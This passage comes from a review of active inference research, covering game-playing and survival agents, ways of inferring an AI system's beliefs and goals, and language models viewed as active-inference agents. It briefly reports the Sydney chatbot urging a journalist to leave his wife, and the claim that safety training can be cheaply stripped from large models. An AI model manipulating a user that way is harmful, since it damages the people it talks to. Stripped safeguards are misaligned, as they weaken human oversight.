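The games also suited AXIOM because its built-in assumptions are close to the regularities that VERSES, the company that developed both, says the games share: objects, sparse interactions and locally linear motion. The company notes that it published these regularities and that any other agent could exploit them. The rival systems had to learn them from experience, and in games where they did no better than chance after 10,000 steps, they improved with more training. AXIOM's results therefore show how much suitable prior knowledge can speed up learning, but not that active inference learns faster than the rival methods when both start with the same knowledge.

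### Learning an arcade game from scratch

In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) gave their agent no built-in knowledge of objects. They tested it on a small arcade game in which a ball knocks out rows of targets while bombs fall towards the paddle. The agent received a 12 by 9 pixel image of the screen, its paddle's position, and signals marking rewards and punishments.

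The agent first watched 10,000 frames of random play and grouped the pixels that varied together. It then saw about 170 games, each 100 frames long and containing a reward. After each game, it discarded transitions that led to punishment and states that had no path to or from a reward within 32 transitions. This stage ended when the agent had found 64 rewarded states it could reach from one another. By then, its model needed only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 allowable transitions.

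Finally, the researchers let the agent act. It planned backwards from the nearest reward, using higher-level states that each covered two time steps. These states predicted where the paddle should be, and the agent chose the move that best fulfilled that prediction. It therefore chose its route as a planner does and, like the arm, acted by fulfilling predictions. In each of 50 games of 200 frames, it collected all 11 available rewards and had no losses.

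After seeing about 27,000 frames, the agent played perfectly from the first of these games. That figure excludes random games that contained no reward, so it understates how much play is needed to train the agent from scratch. Performance also depended on when the second stage ended. When it stopped at 32 mutually reachable rewards, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

The method cannot easily generalise, because the model does not represent space. The agent cannot use a bounce it has seen in one column to predict how the ball would bounce in the next, whereas AXIOM can apply one pattern of movement to every object. The method also favours goals that lead to further goals. Friston and colleagues think it would be very unlikely to learn chess, because checkmate ends the game.

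### Staying alive on a grid

Two studies from 2026 gave agents something like a bodily need. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) compared active inference with agents that try to keep their future paths as varied as possible. Such an agent has no preference for food. If it can choose among five equally good actions, it gains ln 5, or about 1.61, at each step. A dead agent has only one action and gains nothing, so the agent eats to keep more actions available.

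The environment for both kinds of agent was a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. Each step used a unit of energy, and food came and went unpredictably. The active inference agent strongly disfavoured running out of energy and had no preference among other states. It could tell whether a source contained food only when it was there, so staying at a source reduced both the ambiguity of its observations and the risk of running out of energy.

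The active inference agent's behaviour depended on how consistently it followed its best plan. At the most consistent setting, it survived for an average of 4,883 steps but spent 99.8 per cent of its time at one food source. At the least consistent, it explored most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps. At a setting chosen to give the two kinds of agent comparable lifespans, the variety-seeking agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26 per cent of its time on a food source, compared with 3.8 times and 41 per cent for the active inference agent.

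The difference depends partly on the environment. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect an active inference agent to explore more in a world with something to learn in many places.

The agent's behaviour also depends on a number its designers had to choose, the penalty for being dead. A penalty of about 1,382 matches the agent's specified preference of one in a million for having no energy, but it made the agent extremely cautious. With no penalty, the agent rated near-starvation above being well fed at all but the more consistent settings. The designers used 100, which let the agent both survive and explore but corresponds to a preference of about 0.37 for having no energy.

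The variety-seeking agent needed no such number, but its tendency to stay alive also came from a design decision. If the designers had let a dead agent keep choosing among five actions that had no effect, it would have gained as much as a living one, and the living agent would have had no reason to eat.

In the August study, *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) looked for signs of allostasis inside trained networks. Agents on a 7 by 7 grid with three resources and three threats had limited energy and 40 steps to collect the resources safely and without wasting actions. Some agents were spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do, with an added mechanism that adjusted their activity according to their energy. The agents did not plan by expected free energy. Hayes trained some by imitation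 and others by reinforcement learning.

The best agent succeeded in 98.1 per cent of episodes in the basic version of the task. In the hardest version, which combined several kinds of unreliable information and removed the signal for contact with a resource, agents almost never succeeded. An ordinary recurrent network with an added memory trace performed best overall, ahead of the spiking networks.

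Hayes then tested what an observer could predict from the agents' internal states, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Early activity predicted later success with a score of up to 0.80. Predictions of particular events in the next five steps were much weaker, at 0.60 for reaching a resource and 0.58 for running into a threat. Low energy was easy to detect, with a score of about 0.93 even when the analysis left out the variables that explicitly represented energy. However, the agents received their energy level as an input, so traces of it were likely to spread through the network.

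Anticipating a need should also change what an agent does, but the evidence for this is weaker. Switching off the energy-sensitive mechanism changed behaviour only slightly, and the effects varied between models. Preventing activity from persisting in the spiking units lowered the success rate by about 45 percentage points. The agents clearly relied on memory, but the experiment provides little evidence that they succeeded by regulating their energy in advance.

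### Goals set by hand and small worlds

In all these systems, people decided what would count as success, whether by specifying a joint angle, an intended state, a points system or the penalty for dying. The agents learned much about how to succeed, but not what to aim for. Friston and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn its intended states as habits, with a higher level supplying the context, but they leave this for later work. The schema agents of Van de Maele and colleagues also pursue goals chosen in advance, and use the same backward-planning term to reach them.

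The environments are also small, partly because tables of states grow quickly. If one object can be in 100 places, two objects have 10,000 possible arrangements and three have a million. The arcade game had 69,984 states and three actions, which gives about 14.7 billion conceivable transitions. Friston and colleagues attribute the size limit in their study to the tables that ran the game and say their learning method could handle larger problems, but they have not yet shown this for a game of that kind.

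Researchers have used neural networks instead of such tables to apply active inference to larger tasks. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a growing number of studies in which active inference solved standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, often about as well as the usual algorithms. Its own method does not use a learned model of the world, which brings it closer to model-free reinforcement learning. In robotics, slides from a March 2026 workshop at OIST, a research institute in Okinawa, describe the aim of building robots that explore when they are uncertain and pursue goals when they are confident.

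Other recent work still uses simple games. *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, from December 2025, demonstrates its method on a task with three balls. In October 2026, *JAXbounce* introduced a Pong-like game to test active inference beyond low-dimensional environments. One of its agents works from the game's pixels, but a separately trained network interprets them, and the agent plans towards a preference that the designers specified. Reinforcement learning systems had learned to play games like Pong years earlier.

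The leading general-purpose agents in late 2026 are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then partly by reinforcement learning. No agent that plans by expected free energy has shown a comparable range of abilities. AXIOM was tested against specialised game players, so its results do not show how it would compare with language models.

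## Reading beliefs and goals in AI systems

Anyone with the code can look up the preferences of an agent built on active inference, because its designers wrote them into a table or a function. A language model has no such table, because training adjusts billions of numerical weights without labelling any of them as beliefs or preferences. An observer has to infer what the model is trying to do from its behaviour or internal activity, much as psychologists do with animals.

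### Fitting beliefs and preferences to behaviour

Psychiatric researchers sometimes build a simulated agent that reproduces a disorder's symptoms, then look for the parameters that explain those symptoms. *Active Inference*, an April 2026 paper by Philip Wilson, Axel Constant and colleagues, proposes doing the same for AI systems, whether or not their designers used active inference. An observer would look for the beliefs and preferences that would explain the system's behaviour if it planned by expected free energy.

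Wilson and colleagues have not yet fitted such a model to a real AI system. They illustrate the idea with a version of the T-maze in which one arm, chosen at random, contains cheese and the other gives a shock. A sign shows which is which, and the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered. They set the agent's beliefs by hand.

They measure the agent's control over its surroundings by its empowerment:

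$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

Here *I* is the mutual information between the agent's action and its next observation, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over its actions. At the start, both arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent effectively has only two options, an arm or the sign, and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Once it is in an arm, its actions don't affect what it observes next, so its empowerment is zero. After reading the sign, it can bring about three different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

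Wilson and colleagues suggest that oversight should depend on this score. Physical constraints are the only way to control an agent with no empowerment, while highly empowered agents also respond to influences on their preferences. But the three scores belong to one agent at different moments, so under this proposal a system would need a different kind of oversight as soon as it had read a sign. The score also depends on how the observer describes the agent's observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the observations include the agent's position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

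The score also does not show what the agent wants. An agent that liked shocks would read the sign and reach the same 1.585 bits, but it would then go to the other arm.

Observing the agent's choices may not reveal its beliefs and goals either. Suppose the agent has no access to the sign, and an observer sees it choose the left arm 80 per cent of the time. If the agent uses expected free energy to score each arm one step ahead, every combination in this table is consistent with that rate.

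| Belief that the cheese is on the left | Preference | Chooses left | Chooses left after learning that the cheese is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cheese over shock, 16 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 60% | Cheese over shock, 1,024 to 1 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 25% | Shock over cheese, 16 to 1 | 80% | 6% |

Showing the agent where the cheese is would distinguish these cases (last column). But the observer would have to know that the agent believed what it saw, and how consistently it follows its best plan.

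*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews formal work on identifying an agent's goal through experiments. This is possible in principle if the agent sees everything, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

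### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with attempts to read a model's internal activity. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open spaces to mazes.

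The model chose optimal moves 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Obstacles had a larger effect, with the rate falling from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

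A wrong move could mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it had misjudged where things were. To find out which, the researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe was correct about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

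They then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been correct. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's mistakes were optimal moves on that map. This suggests that many of them came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some mistakes would match a faulty map by chance, since more than one of the four possible moves is often optimal. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one at every grid size. The researchers think this happened because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of each position to a single square.

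After the model had written out its reasoning, the map became harder to decode from its internal activity, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent, but the next move became easier to decode. The best probe for plans predicted the move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, up from 41.5 per cent before the reasoning, while guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it, so the researchers also copied in activity from runs in which the agent or goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

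The probes also tested only for beliefs and plans, not preferences. They could show where the model placed the goal square and which moves it was likely to make, but not whether anything inside the model marked that square as wanted. To look for a separate preference, researchers could keep the grid the same and tell the model to avoid the goal square. If the model's map stayed the same while its plan changed, they could look for what else had changed.

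The closest thing to evidence about preferences came from grids with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent when the grid had no key.

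Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean it believed the key might be useful, or that it was drawn to keys whether or not they were. The same two explanations were possible in the maze with the cheese. Telling the model that the key does nothing might help distinguish them, because a mistaken belief should then disappear.

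### Inferring human values

An AI system that tries to learn what people want faces the same problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that this inference will be especially difficult if human minds work by prediction, because our motives then affect the world only through a generative model that contains many beliefs.

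Kulveit gives the example of a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering. She may act in ways that bring them about, and a system that learned from her behaviour could infer that she wanted to fail. Her values may also be poorly defined in situations her model doesn't cover.

How serious this is depends on which version of predictive processing is right. If preferences are separate from forecasts, the pessimist expects to fail but would prefer to succeed. The system then has to estimate both what she expects and what she wants, which is hard, but both questions have a correct answer. If she has only precise predictions, the system may have no further fact to discover about what she wants.

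A commenter on the post replied that standard decision theory already has this problem. In one version of the theory, an operation called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation changes an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing its preferences between options. Kulveit answered that this operation allows a much more limited range of transformations. The commenter also pointed out that at least one version of active inference reproduces expected-utility planning exactly, and such an agent's values would be no harder to infer than any other planner's.

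They also discussed how to test whether animals act to confirm their predictions. Suppose an animal is pushing an object towards a target, and false feedback makes it misjudge where the object is. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal that was minimising prediction error might first push the object to where it had believed the object was. An animal that cared only about the target should take the best route from the object's real position. The commenter conceded that an animal might also go back because it trusted a route it had practised.

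Kulveit gave a 60 per cent chance that active inference is a basic design principle of the mind, but only a 10 per cent chance that Friston's explanation of goals is complete. He preferred the idea that evolution built several goal-directed parts into the predictive system and that these parts compete. If so, a person's choices result from this competition, and the way an AI system phrases its questions could help one part at the expense of another.

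### Conflicting goals

Active inference can combine competing goals by weighting them, as when a birthday lowers the precision of a diner's goal of keeping to her diet. Richard Ngo objects that the theory lacks an account of bargaining between goals. Weighting gives the odds that the diner has cake tonight. A bargain might be that she has cake tonight and apples for the rest of the week, which works only if something makes her keep to it tomorrow. A planner could score the week as a single policy, but only with preferences that already specified how much the cake and the diet counted. An account of bargaining would explain how she arrived at those preferences.

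In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit discusses a more general version of this problem. Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two companies. Social choice theory describes how individual votes produce a collective decision, but the decision is not itself an agent. Kulveit thinks we lack good mathematics for agents made of other agents. In a cult, for example, members may sincerely want whatever the group wants, so a model based on their current preferences would not show anything wrong.

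Conflicting goals also make an AI system harder to interpret. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a New York Times journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit points out that a very capable model could have guessed that the journalist wanted a juicy interview and given him one, though most people saw the episode as simply a failure to align the system with human wishes. Microsoft presumably wanted something else, but it had also told the model to be engaging and helpful. When instructions conflict, almost any behaviour serves somebody's wishes, so behaviour alone is poor evidence of which goal a system was pursuing.

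### Language models as active-inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe language models as unusual active-inference agents. Training on text resembles perception, since the model improves its predictions of an input it doesn't control. Its outputs resemble actions, because people publish them and carry out the plans they contain. In 2023, models mostly lacked a fast connection from the effects of those actions back to their learning. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of the previous one mostly did not feed into it.

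Filan objected that a language model already reads each word it produces before choosing the next. Kulveit agreed that a running model's outputs feed back into its inputs, but said that its deepest assumptions come from training in which it never acts. This might explain some of its errors. If a model invents an expert at the start of an answer, the invention becomes part of its input, and the model may treat it like anything else it has read.

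Kulveit and colleagues predict that a tighter loop between a model's actions and its observations of their effects would make models more aware of themselves. They imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find herself on the screens, she could look for someone with her hair colour, but it would be quicker to wave and see who moves. They also predict that models would develop a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

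The prediction about self-awareness is more convincing, because acting teaches a system things about itself that are hard to learn by watching. But ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting the text it receives, not for having made that text more predictable. If a model's earlier outputs made the internet easier to predict, every model trained on it would benefit, including those that had contributed nothing. A drive to change the world seems more likely if training also rewards a model for the later effects of its outputs.

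A model trained only to predict text also lacks anything like the fixed expectations about temperature or food that active inference attributes to animals. Kulveit suggested that later training supplies a substitute by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubted that these beliefs could be fundamental, since people could remove the safety training from very large models for less than 100 dollars. Kulveit accepted that they are shallower than human motives. People build their picture of the world around needs they had from the start, whereas developers add an assistant's goals to a model that has already learned most of what it knows.

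### Passive learning and agents that use tools

In 2023, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued that generative AI differs fundamentally from living things because organisms learn by acting, which gives them a sense of what matters. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston repeat the argument in *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), saying that current generative models learn almost entirely passively, cannot choose what to read or ignore, and "have no intentions". Kulveit and colleagues had already replied to the 2023 argument, saying that the difference is mostly one of degree and might soon largely disappear.

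The description of generative AI as passive does not fit agents built on language models, which by late 2026 were carrying out long tasks with tools. A coding agent fixing a bug chooses which files to open, runs the program, reads the error message and changes its plan. It therefore selects much of its own input, and the results of its actions can correct its expectations. Developers also train such agents with reinforcement learning, so the results of actions can change the model's weights as well as the text it reads.

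The models behind these agents still learn far more from human writing than from acting in the world. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter for many practical purposes.

The claim that such systems have no intentions is harder to defend, even by active inference's own standards. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues called behaviour intentional if the agent planned towards a particular end state, and they chose that state for their simulated Pong player. A coding agent also gets its goal from someone else, but an employee whose manager asks her to fix a fault still intends to fix it.

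A better test is whether the agent finds another way when its first attempt fails. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) adopts a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. GPT-OSS-20B showed a little of this flexibility when it fetched a key to get past a door, but it could see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues made the whole grid visible partly because language-model agents, including the leading ones at the time, performed poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often retraced their steps for no reason. An agent that scored plans by expected free energy should look for information when its view is limited in this way.

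### Whether wanting needs a body

Tools let an AI agent act, but they don't give it a body to look after. Pezzulo and colleagues say that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing their internal states, so their models of the world include what is good or bad for them. Pezzulo and Levin add that living things must keep rebuilding themselves as their parts age and die. A language model does not have to do this, because people maintain the computers it runs on.

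*The Problem of Meaning* starts from the old problem in artificial intelligence that the information a computer processes means something to its users but nothing to the computer. It argues that minimising expected free energy could give an artificial agent a norm of its own, by which things could go well or badly for it. The paper also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Real autonomy might require a material body.

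The objection depends on what wanting is. If a want is a state that an agent uses to judge its plans, and that persists when the world fails to match it, then a program could have one, just as a program that simulates a calculation really calculates. The simulated agent that still preferred red after learning that its world was blue would already have a simple want. If wanting is instead part of how a living thing keeps itself alive, a program can at most model it, as it can model digestion without digesting anything.

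Human motives give some support to the comparison with calculating. A mother who runs into a burning house acts on a want that no longer serves her own survival. Even if she could acquire that want only because she has bodily needs, a machine might acquire similar states in another way.

Pezzulo and Levin's measure of goals, the "cognitive light cone", does not require a body either. It is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goals a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone extends to the sugar around it, while a person's may include food prices long after her death. Pezzulo and Levin apply the idea to machines as well as organisms, and at its simplest a goal is a preferred state that a system steers towards. The cone measures how far a system's goals extend, but not whether the system has anything at stake in pursuing them.

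A system can want something in this sense without feeling anything. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* reports that AI systems increasingly develop representations of their surroundings and of themselves, but that this does not imply they are conscious. So even clear evidence that a language model had preferences would not show that it minded when they went unmet.
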